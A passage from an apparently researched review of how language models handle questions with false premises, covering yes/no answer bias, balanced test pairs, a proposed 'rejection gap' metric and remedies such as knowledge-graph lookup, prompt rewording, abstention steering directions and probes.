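A model that always says "no" never endorses the course when asked if it approves (p₊ = 0) and always endorses it when asked if it opposes (p₋ = 1), so its stance is 0 and its bias is −1. A model that consistently favours the course has a stance of 1 and a bias of 0.

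This bias still combines the word "no" with its place on the page, so Huang also swapped the order of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" first, and the paper's other figures imply −0.49 when it listed "no" first. The average of the two is the bias towards a word, and half the difference is the bias towards a position:

word bias = ½ × (−0.91 − 0.49) = −0.70

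position bias = ½ × (−0.91 + 0.49) = −0.21

So Sonnet favoured the word "no" and, less strongly, whichever option came last. These estimates use only 43% of the planned sets of answers, because each of the other sets had at least one answer that a program could not read as a clear "yes" or "no".

A model that favors "yes" may prefer the word itself or the affirmative verdict it expresses, and swapping "approve" and "oppose" can't separate the two. Huang therefore had the models answer with letters, with "A" meaning yes and "B" meaning no in half the prompts and the reverse in the other half. Combined with both verbs and both orders, this gives eight versions of each question. Any preference for the affirmative answer that remains once the letters and their order cancel out must be a preference for the verdict. For Sonnet 4.5 this preference was only +0.04, so its bias came almost entirely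 from words and positions.

GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. Its 0.42 bias towards the affirmative verdict was the largest of any model, but its overall bias in the yes/no format was only −0.08. A test that only swapped "approve" and "oppose" would have ranked Luna among the least biased models.

However, the 0.42 depends on how the question is reversed. In another experiment, instead of changing one verb, Huang rewrote the whole question so that "yes" endorsed the opposite course. Luna's bias fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the intervals included zero. The original bias may have come more from the words "approve" and "oppose" than from a general tendency to answer "yes".

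#### Why easy questions hide a bias

Huang also found that a model's bias mattered most on dilemmas where it had no strong preference. The paper models this as follows, where θ is the model's stance from −1 to 1, m is the constant push from the wording, and s is how gradually the answer changes as the stance changes:

p₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s))

p₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s))

The table uses a made-up model with m = −0.4, a push towards "no", and s = 0.2.

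| Stance | Endorses the course when "yes" does so | Endorses it when "no" does so | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided (θ = 0) | 12% | 88% | −0.76 |
| Strongly in favour (θ = 1) | 95% | 99.9% | −0.05 |

The push is the same in both rows, but it has almost no effect when the model has a firm view, so a low bias can mean that the test was too easy to reveal one. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had almost no bias even though it was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so it seems to be robust. Gemini 3 Flash also had a low bias, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fitted model suggests that Gemini had two strong preferences that the test mostly did not reveal.

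This fits the idea that a constant preference for "no" does the most harm when a model's knowledge is weak. The comparison is imperfect because being undecided about a dilemma is different from lacking a fact, but it is another reason to include obscure facts in a test of premise-checking.

#### What carries over to factual questions

The balanced pairs are easy to adapt to questions with false premises. Researchers can replace the "approve" and "oppose" versions with "Is it true that Napoleon's telephone rang?" and "Is it false that Napoleon's telephone rang?", and vary the options and labels as before. Given the Luna result, they should reverse the question in other ways too, such as by asking whether the telephone stayed silent.

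Dilemmas have no answer key, so Huang's method measures only consistency. A model could answer as if Napoleon had a telephone and still pass every balanced pair. The method also assumes that the two questions in a pair have opposite answers. They do on Russell's account, but on Strawson's early account neither "yes" nor "no" is correct when there is no telephone. A version for factual questions therefore needs an answer key, control questions with true premises, and a way for the model to reject the question.

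Free text lets a model reject a premise instead of just answering no. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words, two other models from different families judged that 97.5% of 23,035 replies contained a clear one. The two judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. The decisions also correlated with the models' ratings on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87). Replies about a false premise might be harder to grade, because the grader has to distinguish "it didn't ring" from "there was no telephone".

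### Three invented models

The next table shows how three invented models would do on yes/no questions. The first always answers "no". The second accepts every premise and answers as if the event in the question happened. The third checks premises imperfectly, rejecting 80% of the false ones but also 15% of the true ones. The answer key follows Russell, so the right answer to "Is it false that Napoleon's telephone rang?" is "yes".

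| Questions | Always says "no" | Accepts every premise | Checks premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise, plain | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| False premise, "Is it false that...?" | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Control, plain | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Control, "Is it false that...?" | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Average of all four | 50% | 50% | 82.5% |
| Plain questions, 13% with false premises | 13% | 87% | 84% |

The model that always says "no" would come first on a test with only plain false-premise questions. If the test instead matched the mix in Wang and colleagues' sample of chatbot conversations, where 13% of questions had a false premise, the model that accepts everything would come first, scoring 87%. Averaging the scores for all four kinds of question correctly puts the premise-checker first, but gives the other two models the same score although they behave in opposite ways.

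A better summary is the share of false premises a model rejects minus the share of true ones it rejects. This rejection gap is 100 − 100 = 0 points for the model that always says "no", 0 − 0 = 0 for the one that accepts everything, and 80 − 15 = 65 for the premise-checker. As with accuracy, both rates should be reported alongside the gap, since a gap of 0 can mean that a model rejects everything or that it accepts everything. Subtracting a constant preference for one word, as Bhatt and Ivanova did, can't widen the gap unless the model's scores already differ between true and false premises.

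The 87% is reasonable if the aim is to measure usefulness, because a model that never objects also never wrongly objects to an ordinary question. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in real systems when they compared direct answering with several remedies, including special prompts, fact-checking, further training and switching off the "false premise heads" described earlier. In almost every setting, remedies that did better on false premises did worse on true ones. With false premises weighted at 13%, direct answering had the best overall score.

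That ranking depends on the assumption that 13% of questions have a false premise. The invented premise-checker overtakes the model that accepts everything once the share reaches about 16%. The 13% is a rough estimate, and the share is about a quarter among the Reddit questions in the collection that Wagner used. The weighting also treats an unneeded correction as equally bad as an uncorrected falsehood, which seems wrong for some medical questions.

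### Looking the premise up

One remedy is to check the premise against a database before the model answers. Qin, Li and colleagues (*Don't Let It Hallucinate*, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to turn each question into a formal statement, such as Nominated(film, award). A search program then found related facts in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. A model compared the statement with these facts to detect false premises. When it detected one, the system added a note that the question had a false premise before another model answered it.

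The table shows how well two models spotted false premises in questions about films and other arts.

| Model and evidence | False premises flagged | Controls flagged | Rejection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no search | 44% | 27% | 18 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, closest single fact | 60% | 13% | 47 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, group of connected facts | 94% | 1% | 93 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no search | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
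| Llama 3.1 8B, closest single fact | 80% | 13% | 67 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, group of connected facts | 81% | 60% | 21 points |

(The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.)

Looking up the facts clearly improved detection here. Llama flagged nearly every question without a search and became far more selective when given the single closest fact. Its accuracy rose only from 78% to 81%, because most of the questions had false premises and it had already flagged most of those. The best kind of search differed between the two models, so the 93-point gap may not apply to other systems.

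On a separate set of claims checked against Wikipedia, the search raised the share of false claims that GPT-4o-mini flagged from 19% to 94%, but it also raised the share of true claims flagged from 1.5% to 16%. This is still a large improvement, though the model would object to about one true claim in six.

#### Better answers or more answers of "no"

The evidence is weaker for the answers themselves. With the added notes, six models answered 89.5% to 95.2% of the arts questions correctly, compared with 83.8% to 93.3% when asked directly. But the correct answer was "no" for every false-premise question and "yes" for every control, and the dataset contains six false versions of each true question. A program that always answered "no" would therefore score about 86%, more than GPT-4o-mini did when asked directly. A general warning that the question "may" have a false premise, with no lookup,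 raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 92.4%, the same as the full method.

The controls, which are questions with true premises, give some evidence that the remedy did more than add "no" answers in most of the models. Qin and colleagues report that four of the six models got more controls right after the remedy, by a net 15 to 35 questions, while GPT-3.5 got 10 fewer right and Mistral-7B got 14 fewer. However, these counts seem to refer to the full set of 4,969 questions, while the accuracies fit a sample of 105 questions with only 15 controls. With so few controls, one more error would lower the control score by nearly 7 percentage points.

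The arts questions also don't test premise-checking in the sense used here. "Is Hercules a cast member of *The Return of the King*?" asks about the false claim directly, so "no" is an ordinary denial. "When did Hercules film his scenes?" would be a better test because it assumes he was in the film.

One of the paper's examples shows that the method can reach the right answer for a poor reason. The question was whether *The Dark Knight* won an award at the 16th Screen Actors Guild Awards. The search returned a fact linking the film to the 81st Academy Awards, and the system flagged a false premise. The flag was correct, but winning one award doesn't rule out winning another. The system treated a claim missing from the database as false, which works only if the database is nearly complete. The arts questions were built from the same database that the system searched, so this weakness would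 rarely have lowered its score. Web pages are much less complete, which may be why web search did so little to stop Gemini rejecting true premises about cancer.

### Rewording the question

An older remedy never looks at the facts. Xu and Ma (2024), in *DecoPrompt*, found that models were more likely to go along with a falsehood when the wording of the prompt was less predictable to them. Their method takes several wordings of a prompt and has the model score each one by its average surprise:

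average surprise = (1/m) × Σ −log p(token given the tokens before it)

Here m is the number of tokens in the prompt. The method uses the wording with the lowest score. For example, when asked about "Alexander Whitley", the supposed inventor of "ZeroGravity Boots", Llama-2-13b-chat invented a career for him under one wording but questioned whether he existed under a slightly more predictable one.

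The table shows how often four models hallucinated an answer. Some prompts described invented people, while others credited a celebrity with a book whose actual author the model could identify.

| Model | Invented people, before | After | Wrong authors, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 7.3% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 14.7% | 11.1% | 49.0% | 45.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 68.0% | 55.6% | 68.0% | 59.0% |
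| Vicuna-13B | 38.1% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 41.0% |

For invented people, a reply counted as a success if it contained a phrase such as "no record of", "cannot provide" or "I apologize", so a model could have succeeded by apologizing every time. For the books, a model had to name the true author, so a refusal would have counted as a failure. The improvements for books were smaller, at 0 to 9 points, but they are better evidence that rewording helped the models use what they knew.

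Xu and Ma included no questions with true premises, so we can't calculate a rejection gap or tell whether the chosen wordings also made the models reject questions about real people and correctly named authors.

### Turning abstention up

Altering a model's internal activity can also change its behavior. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differ only in the part that makes one unanswerable. For example, "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" has an answer, but "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" does not, because the novel is invented. From 64 such pairs, they calculated a direction in Qwen3-4B's internal activity in the same way as a truth direction, but with unanswerable and answerable questions in place of true and false statements. They did the same for ambiguous questions and harmful requests.

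Adding one of these "abstention directions" to the model's activity in some middle layers made the model abstain more often on questions about invented things and on ambiguous ones. It also increased abstention on the answerable versions. Random directions of the same strength had no clear effect on either, so the abstention directions do control abstention. But they seem to work largely by making the model more reluctant to answer, whether or not something is wrong with the question.

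The directions also affected other kinds of questions. Subtracting the direction for harmful requests made Qwen invent an actress for "Susie Trenton", a made-up character it had previously said it didn't recognize. The directions for invented things and harmful requests overlapped only slightly (cosine similarity 0.19), but the two kinds of abstention apparently share some mechanisms. Trying to make a model refuse fewer harmless requests could therefore also make it accept more false premises.

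Itai and colleagues measured whether the model abstained, but not whether its remaining answers were right. They also tested only two small models, with questions built the same way as those used to find the directions. The matched pairs are still a clear improvement on taking answerable and unanswerable questions from unrelated collections. Directions found that way had less effect, probably because they also reflected differences in topic and style.

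### Checking only suspicious questions

A direction or probe may be more useful for deciding when to check a premise than for making a model cautious about everything. Wagner took the instruction that had made a model challenge sound and false premises alike, and included it only when a probe of the model's internal activity marked the question as suspicious. This tripled the precision of the model's challenges (the share that were justified).

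The probe's weaknesses limit what this approach can show. Wagner tested the probe on a standard collection of answerable and unanswerable questions, where it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1. But a program that used only the words in each question scored 0.87 on the same collection, because many of the unanswerable questions are about philosophy and the answerable ones are not. The probe was much less accurate on the Reddit questions, where both kinds come from the same forum.

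Wagner also used the probe to decide which Reddit questions a model should answer, aiming for it to answer at most 15% of those with false premises. Four of the five models met this target, with rates of 7 to 9% on new questions, but to do so they had to reject at least three-quarters of the questions that had nothing wrong with them.
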